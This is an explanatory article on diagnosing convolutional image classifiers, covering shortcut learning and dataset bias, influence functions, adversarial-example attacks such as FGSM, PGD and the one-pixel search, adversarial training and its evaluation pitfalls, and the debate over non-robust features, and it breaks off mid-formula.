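# Diagnosing convolutional networks with adversarial examples, influence functions and blind-spot search

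## Why test accuracy does not show what a network has learned

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into classes. Its developers train it on correctly labelled images, then usually judge it by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on labelled images held back from training. Test accuracy predicts fairly well how the network will do on more images of the same kind, but it is a poor guide to the evidence the network uses. For example, a network may recognise seabirds by the water behind them. If the seabirds in the test images also float on water, it can score as well as a network that relies on beaks and feathers.

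*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of one underlying problem, shortcut learning. Researchers who diagnose a network start with one that is already trained, often with a good score, and want to know which rules it follows.

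### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers, which programmers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1; a colour picture has three numbers per pixel. The first layer of a convolutional network runs a set of small filters over this grid. Each filter is a grid of numbers called weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath it and adds up the products to get the filter's response. A filter with positive weights on its left side and equally large negative weights on its right gives a strong response where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, and a response of zero on a plain patch. The network then replaces negative responses with zero (an operation called ReLU), and the resulting grid is the filter's feature map.

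The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, and so on. One of the networks attacked in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) begins with 96 filters of 3 by 3 and has 192 filters in its later layers. In some layers the filters move two positions at a time instead of one, which shrinks the maps, so a single response in a high layer depends on a large region of the image. According to *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), filters in low layers mostly respond to textures and filters in high layers more often to parts of objects, although in an ordinary network one filter usually responds to a mixture of both.

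Fully connected layers follow the last convolutional layer, and each of their outputs is a weighted sum of all the inputs to that layer. Researchers did much of the early diagnostic work on AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. A network's representation of an image is the set of activations that its inner layers compute from the image. The image's embedding is the vector of numbers just before the output layer, and images with nearby embeddings receive similar scores. A feature, in the broad sense, is any quantity computed from the image that can count as evidence for a class, such as the output of a whisker detector or the average amount of blue.

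The output layer turns the embedding into one score $s_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "horse" give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.84. This confidence is computed from the same weights as the answer, not from how often the network has been right on similar images, so a wrong answer can have a confidence of 0.99.

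### How training sets the weights

Training needs a measure of how bad an answer is. For most classifiers this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If the picture in the example does show a cat, the loss is 0.17; if it shows a horse, the loss is 3.17. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write $L(z_i, \theta)$ for the loss on training example $z_i$ (an image with its label) when the weights are $\theta$. The aim of training is to find the weights with the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples:

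$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a network with millions of weights, so training proceeds in small steps. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Back-propagation computes all the slopes layer by layer, starting from the output. Training then moves every weight a short way against its slope and repeats with another batch of images. For example, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used 128 images per step and went through one of their datasets 300 times. Back-propagation can also compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, with the weights held fixed, and many adversarial attacks use these slopes.

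A simple two-class model shows what the gradient rewards. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and let the score be $\theta^\top x$, a weighted sum of the pixels $x$. The loss is $\log(1+\exp(-y\theta^\top x))$, and Koh and Liang give its gradient as

$$-\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)\,y\,x, \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 for an image on which the model is undecided and 0.01 for one that the model gets right with 99% confidence, so the second image changes the weights only a fiftieth as much. Once some cue yields confident correct answers on most of the training images, those images have little further effect on the weights. This happens whether or not the cue is sensible, because the formula contains labels and pixels but no term for why a label is right.

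### Five datasets

Most of the experiments on these networks draw on a handful of public image collections.

- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 60,000 images for training.
- CIFAR-10: small colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- ImageNet: photographs of many sizes in a large number of object classes, which researchers bring to a common size first (227 by 227 pixels in the work of Su and colleagues).
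- CelebA: 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes/no labels each, such as "Smiling" or "Wearing Lipstick".
- Waterbirds: birds that Sagawa and colleagues cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land, for the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds.

### How a wrong cue earns full marks

Dataset bias is a mismatch between the images collected for a dataset and the images a network will be used on. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, explain it with a toy case. Suppose that all the dogs in the training images are black and all the cats are white or brown. A network can then separate the classes perfectly by colour alone and reach a very low loss, without using other visible features such as noses and whiskers. But it will classify a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

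Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, trained AlexNet to predict attribute labels for CelebA faces. They took two faces and either masked the mouth or pasted another mouth over it. The score for "lipstick" hardly changed, so the network must have been using other parts of the picture. Yet its error rate on lipstick was 8.1%, lower than its average of 11.1% over all attributes. When the team compared the relationships between attributes inside the network with those that people consider reasonable, lipstick was among the four most biased attributes. Two edited faces don't show how common such behaviour is, and it is not always clear whether a cue is wrong or merely indirect. Zhang and his co-authors mention rosy cheeks as a doubtful case for lipstick.

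A network trained on CelebA could predict "Wearing Lipstick" fairly accurately without using the lips, because that label is strongly correlated with others. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, measured a correlation of 0.802 between "Wearing Lipstick" and "Heavy Makeup", and of −0.789 between "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male" (a label that records how someone classified the face by its appearance). *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reported that 99% of lipstick wearers in a set of face images with the same attribute list were also labelled "Female". If "Male" and "Wearing Lipstick" each applied to exactly half of the images, a correlation of −0.789 would mean that predicting lipstick for every face not labelled "Male", and for no others, is right about 89% of the time. The trained network was right 91.9% of the time. It did not necessarily use this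 rule, but the rule would have been nearly as accurate.

A test set from the same source as the training set has the same bias, so it does not help here. Even when the test images include exceptions, average accuracy can hide errors on them. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA for a different task, telling blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of their 162,770 training images (0.9%) show blond men. On a test set with the same proportions, a network that got every blond man wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

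The effect can be measured on Waterbirds because the dataset was deliberately built with a bias. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare combinations reliably. To compute average accuracy, they then weighted each combination by its share of the training set. The table gives their results for standard training. Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy on the combination where the network does worst.

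| Task | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA: blond or dark hair | 94.8% | 41.1% |

With two possible answers, 60% is not much better than tossing a coin, and 41.1% is worse. Accuracy on the training images would not have revealed the problem either, since it was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. The networks had fitted the exceptions they trained on without learning a rule that works on new ones. The researchers found the failure because they had built one bias themselves and picked the other in advance, so they knew which groups to check. Someone with an ordinary dataset does not know which groups to check.

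The problem did not end with the networks of the 2010s. Waterbirds was still a benchmark in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). Vision transformers, a newer design that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, also rely on context. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes ImageNet sports classes in which the people in the picture, rather than the labelled object, can drive the prediction. *UNBOX* (2026) also names backgrounds and simple geometric patterns as common spurious cues, which are features that go with the label in the training data but have no proper bearing on it. Such cues can differ between models with similarly strong accuracy. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found quite distinct ones in a ResNet and a second model on a task about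 glasses, so the accuracy figures did not show which model to prefer.

### Three questions to put to a trained network

Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, surveyed the attempts to look behind the score and sorted those under the heading "diagnosis of CNN representations" into five directions:

1. analysing the network's features from a global view, for instance how the images of each class are distributed in its representation;
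2. finding the image regions that contribute most to an output;
3. estimating vulnerable points, where a minimal change to the input flips the prediction;
4. refining representations after an analysis of the feature space;
5. discovering biased representations, with the lipstick network as the example.

Three lines of work from this survey correspond to three practical questions, though not quite along the survey's own divisions.

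*Which small change to this image alters the answer?* In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a change a person hardly notices can make a network misclassify an image, and they named such altered images adversarial examples. Su and colleagues did this by changing a single pixel. The survey lists both papers under vulnerable points. The answer concerns one image and images very close to it, and looking for it doesn't require the training data. Szegedy and colleagues also used the term "blind spots", which now more often means a coherent group of inputs on which a model does much worse than its overall accuracy suggests.

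Koh and Liang asked which training images produced a given prediction. They estimated how the prediction would have differed if a particular training image had been missing, without training the network again. Zhang and Zhu also list their paper among the attacks, which fits only part of it. Koh and Liang did construct adversarial images, but they did so by altering training images, and their main concern was to trace predictions back to data. An experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows why it is not enough to examine the test image. The researchers put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep and left the images of cows alone. Afterwards the network often mistook sheep without a red square for cows. Inspecting such a test image cannot reveal the cause, because the cause is the absence of the square. Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting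 the regions behind a prediction, missed it for this reason, but the square was visible in the most influential training image.

*On which kinds of image is the network wrong?* This question concerns a whole population of images. Lakkaraju and colleagues looked for errors that the network makes with high confidence, assuming that a biased training set produces them in clumps, like the white dogs, and not at random. The survey places this work under the refinement of representations, but the method treats the network as a black box that returns a label and a confidence, and it requires neither the weights nor the training images. Someone must supply the true label of each image the method selects, and the number of labels that person can provide limits the search.

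## How adversarial examples are computed and what they measure

Anyone who looks for a small change that alters a network's answer must first decide what counts as small. Let $x$ be the list of the image's pixel values and $r$ the change to them, so that the network receives $x+r$. Researchers measure the size of $r$ with a norm, usually one of these:

- $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
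- $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.
- $\|r\|_0$ is the number of values that change at all, however much each one changes.

A threat model consists of a norm and an upper limit $\varepsilon$. The usual one for CIFAR-10 is $\|r\|_\infty \le 8/255$, which lets every value change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. For ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255. None of the three norms measures what a person sees. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change under all of them, though hardly anyone would notice it. The limit also matters, because an attacker who may change each value by more than half the brightness range can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could then be right (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*).

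### The shortest way to a wrong answer

Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong class $l$ and looked for the nearest image that the network $f$ assigns to it:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in the valid range. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so the team minimised $c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,l)$ instead. The loss is low when the network outputs $l$, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily the size of the change is penalised. Raising $c$ makes the change smaller, but if $c$ is too high, the change no longer flips the output to $l$. The team used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and searched over $c$ for a change only just large enough to flip the output.

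The result estimates how far an image lies from the decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where the network's predicted class changes. The distance was tiny for every image and network the team tried. On AlexNet, a typical change of 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two brightness steps, was enough to make the network label various objects "ostrich".

Distance to the decision boundary and test accuracy are separate properties. On MNIST, a linear classifier with very strong weight regularization made 20% errors on test images, and making it fail on every training image took an average change of 0.14 per pixel. A network with two hidden layers made only 1.54% errors on test images, but a change of 0.065 was enough to make it fail on every training image. Random noise is a poor way to detect how close the boundary is. Gaussian noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, caused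 the same network to fail on only 4.3% of training images.

The perturbations also worked on other networks. The team trained two small networks on separate halves of MNIST, computed perturbations for one, enlarged them to 0.1 and gave the perturbed images to the other. The second network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. A tester can therefore attack a network without access to its weights by training a substitute.

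Multiplying together bounds on how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs gives a bound for the whole network. A small enough product proves that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds between 2.75 and 11 for AlexNet's eight layers. Their product is about 790,000, which is far too large to rule out adversarial examples but doesn't prove that they exist.

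### Why many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, and that any linear model with enough input dimensions has the same weakness. Earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to the networks' extreme non-linearity.

Consider a linear two-class model whose score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with every weight either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. If each pixel changes by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each change adds $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ to the score, for a total of 1.0. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$. The model gives an image with a score of $-0.4$ a probability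 of 0.40 for the positive class. Matching the changes to the signs of the weights raises this to 0.65 and flips the prediction, while random signs leave it at about 0.40.

The effect grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values. With weights of the same size, an aligned change moves the score by 15.5 and a random change moves it by about 0.04.

In a deep network, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel takes the place of the weight. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes these slopes once and moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

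$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method measures how steeply the loss rises close to the image when all the pixels change at once. For a linear model, it gives the worst possible change exactly. Changing each pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.25$, which is visible but leaves digits readable, raised the error of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

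The linear argument explains these results well, but it is incomplete. Networks with ReLU units are made of linear pieces, and the argument assumes that an image and its FGSM version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites figures in which FGSM's error rate on ImageNet stayed around 63–69% for every $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32 brightness steps, which suggests that increasing $\varepsilon$ does little to improve an attack that takes a single straight step.

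Even untrained networks can have adversarial examples. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri et al., 2021) proved that one step along the gradient flips the classification of a two-layer network with random weights. For an input of $d$ numbers, the step is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the input. The existence of an adversarial example is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a bad cue from its data. Learning about cues requires studying what the perturbation contains.

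### Searching the whole allowance

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step by many shorter ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the allowance around the image. At each step it recomputes the slopes and moves every pixel by $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and an allowance of 8. Seven steps could move a pixel 14 levels, so the projection is often needed.

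Projected gradient descent (PGD) estimates the highest loss that any permitted change to an image can cause. The loss surface has many peaks, so the attack could stop at a low one. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports a test of this in which PGD was restarted 100,000 times on each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The paper conjectures that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The test is good evidence about gradient-based attacks on the networks studied, but it doesn't rule out rare, much higher peaks.

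Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after such an attack, and it depends on how much computation the attack uses. One of the team's CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps.

### Changing a single pixel

Su and colleagues limited $\|r\|_0$ instead. Their attack may change only one pixel, but by any amount. Slopes are of little use here, because they describe tiny changes and the attack needs a large one. The team used differential evolution, a search by trial and selection:

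1. Generate 400 candidates at random, each consisting of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values.
2. Create 400 new candidates, each by combining three randomly chosen old ones.
3. Apply each candidate to the image and read off the network's class probabilities.
4. Compare each new candidate with its predecessor and keep the better one, meaning the one that gives the target class a higher probability or the true class a lower one.
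5. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, or stop early once the probability passes a set threshold.

The search needs the network's probabilities but not its weights. The table gives the success rates from the latest version of the paper for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. An attack counts as a success if the network predicts any wrong class.

| Network | Kaggle test images, evolution | Kaggle test images, random guessing | Original test images, evolution |
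|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The Kaggle images come from a competition version of the test set that includes blurred, rotated or damaged pictures, and the team also attacked pictures that the networks already misclassified. On the original set they attacked only correctly classified images, so the last column better measures how often changing one pixel breaks a correct prediction. They also attacked AlexNet on 150 ImageNet images and succeeded on 16.04% of them. The average confidence in the wrong class was only 22.91%, because the search aimed to lower confidence in the true class rather than raise it in another.

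The one-pixel attack reveals a network's sensitivity to changes in a single pixel. Su and colleagues took their result as a sign that adversarial examples may not need to be explained by the accumulation of many small changes. But the attack changed the chosen pixel by 123 to 158 brightness levels on average, and this large change in one place exploits a different weakness from the one FGSM exploits. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a network may be vulnerable to one kind of attack and not to the other. The attack also shows which classes lie close together for a network, since changing one pixel got cats classified as dogs far more easily than as cars.

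### Are single units the right thing to read?

People often try to understand an inner layer one unit at a time. They collect the images that activate a unit most strongly and name the unit after what those images have in common. Szegedy and colleagues also tested this practice in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in a layer, the usual method picks the images with the highest $\langle \phi(x), e_i\rangle$, which is the activation of unit $i$. They replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, which mixes all the units with random weights, and picked the images with the highest $\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$.

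The images selected by random directions resembled one another as much as those selected by single units. On MNIST, one random direction selected digits with a loop at the lower left, and another selected digits with a round stroke at the top. AlexNet gave similar results on ImageNet photographs. The team concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

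In the comparison, people judged rows of images by eye, with no score for how related the images were. It also covered only the images that produced the strongest responses, which are a small part of what a unit responds to. Still, it shows that finding beaks in all of a unit's top images doesn't establish that the network keeps its evidence for beaks in that unit, because a random mixture of units might pass the same test. The output layer also adds up weighted activations, so a class score depends on a direction across many units.

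### Training on the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of ordinary images and fresh FGSM examples. Its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size left the error at 86.2%. This is what the linear example suggests, because random changes rarely move the score far enough for the network to learn from them.

Mądry and colleagues put the aim into a single objective, now the standard definition of adversarial training:

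$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted change $\delta$ with the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, for each batch, the program runs PGD on every image with the weights held fixed, then updates the weights on the results. With seven PGD steps, each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

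Adversarial training also requires a network with more capacity than ordinary training does. On MNIST, the team's smallest networks could learn the digits from ordinary images, but under PGD training they failed to learn and assigned every image to the same class. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack. PGD training is still in use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four ImageNet networks trained with three PGD steps.

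### When a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack shows that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can fail simply because it is too weak to find one. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

FGSM has misled people about how robust a network is. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large allowance, the networks fitted the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 16/255 that classified 74.61% of unaltered images correctly but none under a strong attack, so its ordinary accuracy gave no sign of the failure. PGD can also overstate robustness. Another network in the same paper scored 51.31% against fifty steps of PGD and 42.43% against the stronger test.

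Gradient masking is a separate cause of failure. The network still has adversarial examples nearby, but the slope of its loss no longer points towards them. For example, multiplying all of a network's final scores by 1,000 keeps them in the same order, so its answers and its adversarial examples don't change. But the probability of the top class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the slope of the loss to zero. FGSM then returns the original image, and a careless tester may wrongly conclude that the network is perfectly robust. Rounding pixel values before classification has a similar effect, because the slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere.

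To guard against such mistakes, researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks listed in *Auto-ART* (2026). Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a loss that rescaling the scores doesn't affect. The third looks for the smallest successful change, like Szegedy's method, and the fourth is a random search that doesn't use slopes. When AutoAttack's developers ran it on more than 50 defended networks, robust accuracy was often over ten percentage points lower than the published figure. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses AutoAttack as the standard test.

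AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists cases where a more specific attack lowered accuracy further. One defence added a new component to an existing CIFAR-10 network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its score fell to 64.20% when testers used perturbations computed on the original network. The original network scored 66.56% on its own, so the apparent gain of almost five points was a small loss. Another network, whose units switch on and off abruptly, dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% with more restarts of the random search.

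Only a proof can show that no permitted change to an image will make a network misclassify it. One small network on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Robust accuracy in 2026 and its price

In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the usual limit of 8/255 and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and its training used 300 million synthetic images, several thousand times as many as CIFAR-10 itself contains. The leaderboard also lists a network with ordinary training, which scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

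The gap of about one percentage point between these two rows understates how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a network robust. The robust network is much larger and was trained on far more images, and the best ordinary networks reach 99.50%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all the networks on RobustBench with ones that had no adversarial training. Each gap in the table is an average difference in ordinary accuracy, in percentage points.

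| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust networks compared | 98 | 30 |
| Average robust accuracy | 53.44% | 46.69% |
| Average accuracy on unaltered images | 87.49% | 73.12% |
| Gap to the same or a similar design with ordinary training | −7.59 | −8.52 |
| Gap to the best ordinary network | −12.01 | −17.88 |

Comparing each adversarially trained network with an ordinary one of similar design gives the fairer estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the best ordinary networks differ in other ways as well. Bunzel had to use a related design for more than half of the CIFAR-10 networks, but the exact matches alone give almost the same gap, −7.92. The averages also include networks from as early as 2018, but even the ten most robust ImageNet networks average 77.94% on unaltered images, 13 points below the best ordinary network.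 The gap may still shrink, as *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports higher accuracy on both unaltered and adversarial images when a classifier also learns from the internal representations of an image generator.

Perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 is probably unattainable. The team that trained the 73.71% network fitted curves to its results and found that more computing power, larger networks and better synthetic images all raise robust accuracy, but only up to a ceiling below 100%. The team then showed people the attacked images that the network got wrong, and people misclassified many of them too. Some changes within the limit evidently alter what a person sees, and an error on such an image is not evidence of a fault in the network.

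## What adversarial examples reveal about the features a network uses

A tiny perturbation that makes a network label a bird as a cat looks like faint noise when viewed on its own. It may be a meaningless pattern that happens to exploit a weakness in one network's weights, or it may contain patterns that occur more often in photographs of cats but are too faint for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary image datasets are full of this second kind of pattern, that networks learn these patterns because they help classify images, and that attacks work by altering them.

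### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The team's definitions cover a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The team rescales each feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all images. A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, for some $\rho > 0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

It is robustly useful if this still holds, for some $\gamma > 0$, after an attacker has made whichever permitted change $\delta$ harms it most:

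$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this test even with $\gamma = 0$. The attack then pushes the average below zero, and the feature points to the wrong class.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what this means for a linear feature, a weighted sum of pixels $a^\top x$ divided by its standard deviation $\sigma_a$ over the images. If the attacker may make a change of length $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, the robust usefulness is

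$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma_a}$$

Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.3 and weights of length 1, and the attacker has $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If $\sigma_a$ is 10, the attack lowers the feature's usefulness by 0.05, to 0.25. If $\sigma_a$ is 0.5, the attack lowers it by 1, to −0.7. Features are fragile when they measure something that hardly varies from image to image, because a small change to the image is then large by comparison. Goh plotted simple linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 and found that the fine-grained ones were fragile, but none was very useful alone. Adding up many of them produced a feature that was both useful and non-robust.

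### Rebuilding the training images

If fragile features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should produce a more robust network without any adversarial training. Ilyas and his co-authors tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, a convolutional network of 50 layers:

1. Train one network adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. For each training image $x$, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
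3. Change the starting image in 1,000 gradient steps until its embedding in the robust network is close to the embedding of $x$.
4. Give the result the label of $x$, and train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

Because the starting image is chosen at random, anything left over from it has no connection with the new label. The only predictive features that remain should be those that the robust network computes. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. The control images still look much like their starting images, so most of the labels seem wrong to a person.

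The table shows accuracy on the original test images. An $\ell_2$ change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 2.3 brightness steps.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack, length 0.25 | Attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
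| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. The training data therefore affect robustness, although the network was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Networks with other architectures gave the same results on both sets, so the images probably do not just encode the weights of the network that generated them.

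### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The better-known experiment keeps the fragile features and makes everything else misleading. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class as the target for each training image, then used 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinary network predict that class, keeping the perturbation's length within 0.5. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class. The target was random in one version of the training set, while in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". To a person, both training sets look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

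The team trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
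| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. A network that learned visible shapes from the next-class set would call every bird a cat and score close to zero. To get birds right, the second network must have learned to recognise them from the images labelled "bird". In CIFAR-10 the class before "bird" is "automobile", so all of those images show cars with a bird perturbation added, and the evidence for "bird" can only have come from the perturbation. Since the network then recognised real, unperturbed birds, ordinary photographs of birds must contain the same evidence. The perturbation therefore exploited more than a quirk of the first network.

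The team checked the argument by generating the next-class set with an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change under such small perturbations. These perturbations carried little information about the target class. A network trained on that set scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so this time it had learned the visible shapes.

Two replies narrowed the conclusions the experiment supports. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that with random targets, even robust features can become slightly correlated with the new label, because the attack shifts them slightly toward it. He trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features and reached 23.5% test accuracy from the random-target set, but only 6.81% from the next-class set. The lower figures in the last row of the table are therefore the better evidence.

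Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. He trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, for only two passes through CIFAR-10, then collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified and kept its wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the real test set. He concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team agreed and explained how this can happen. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network can learn from this to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. Learning from wrong labels therefore doesn't by itself show that the features are invisible, but the next-class set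 does, because its visible content always supports a wrong answer.

### Perturbations that contain no features

Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbations made to fool one network often fool others. Non-robust features would explain this, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from these images, the more often attacks made for the ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that design.

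Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build perturbations that don't transfer. Besides the network $f$ under attack, he trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random weights. His attack searches for an image $x'$ near the original that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

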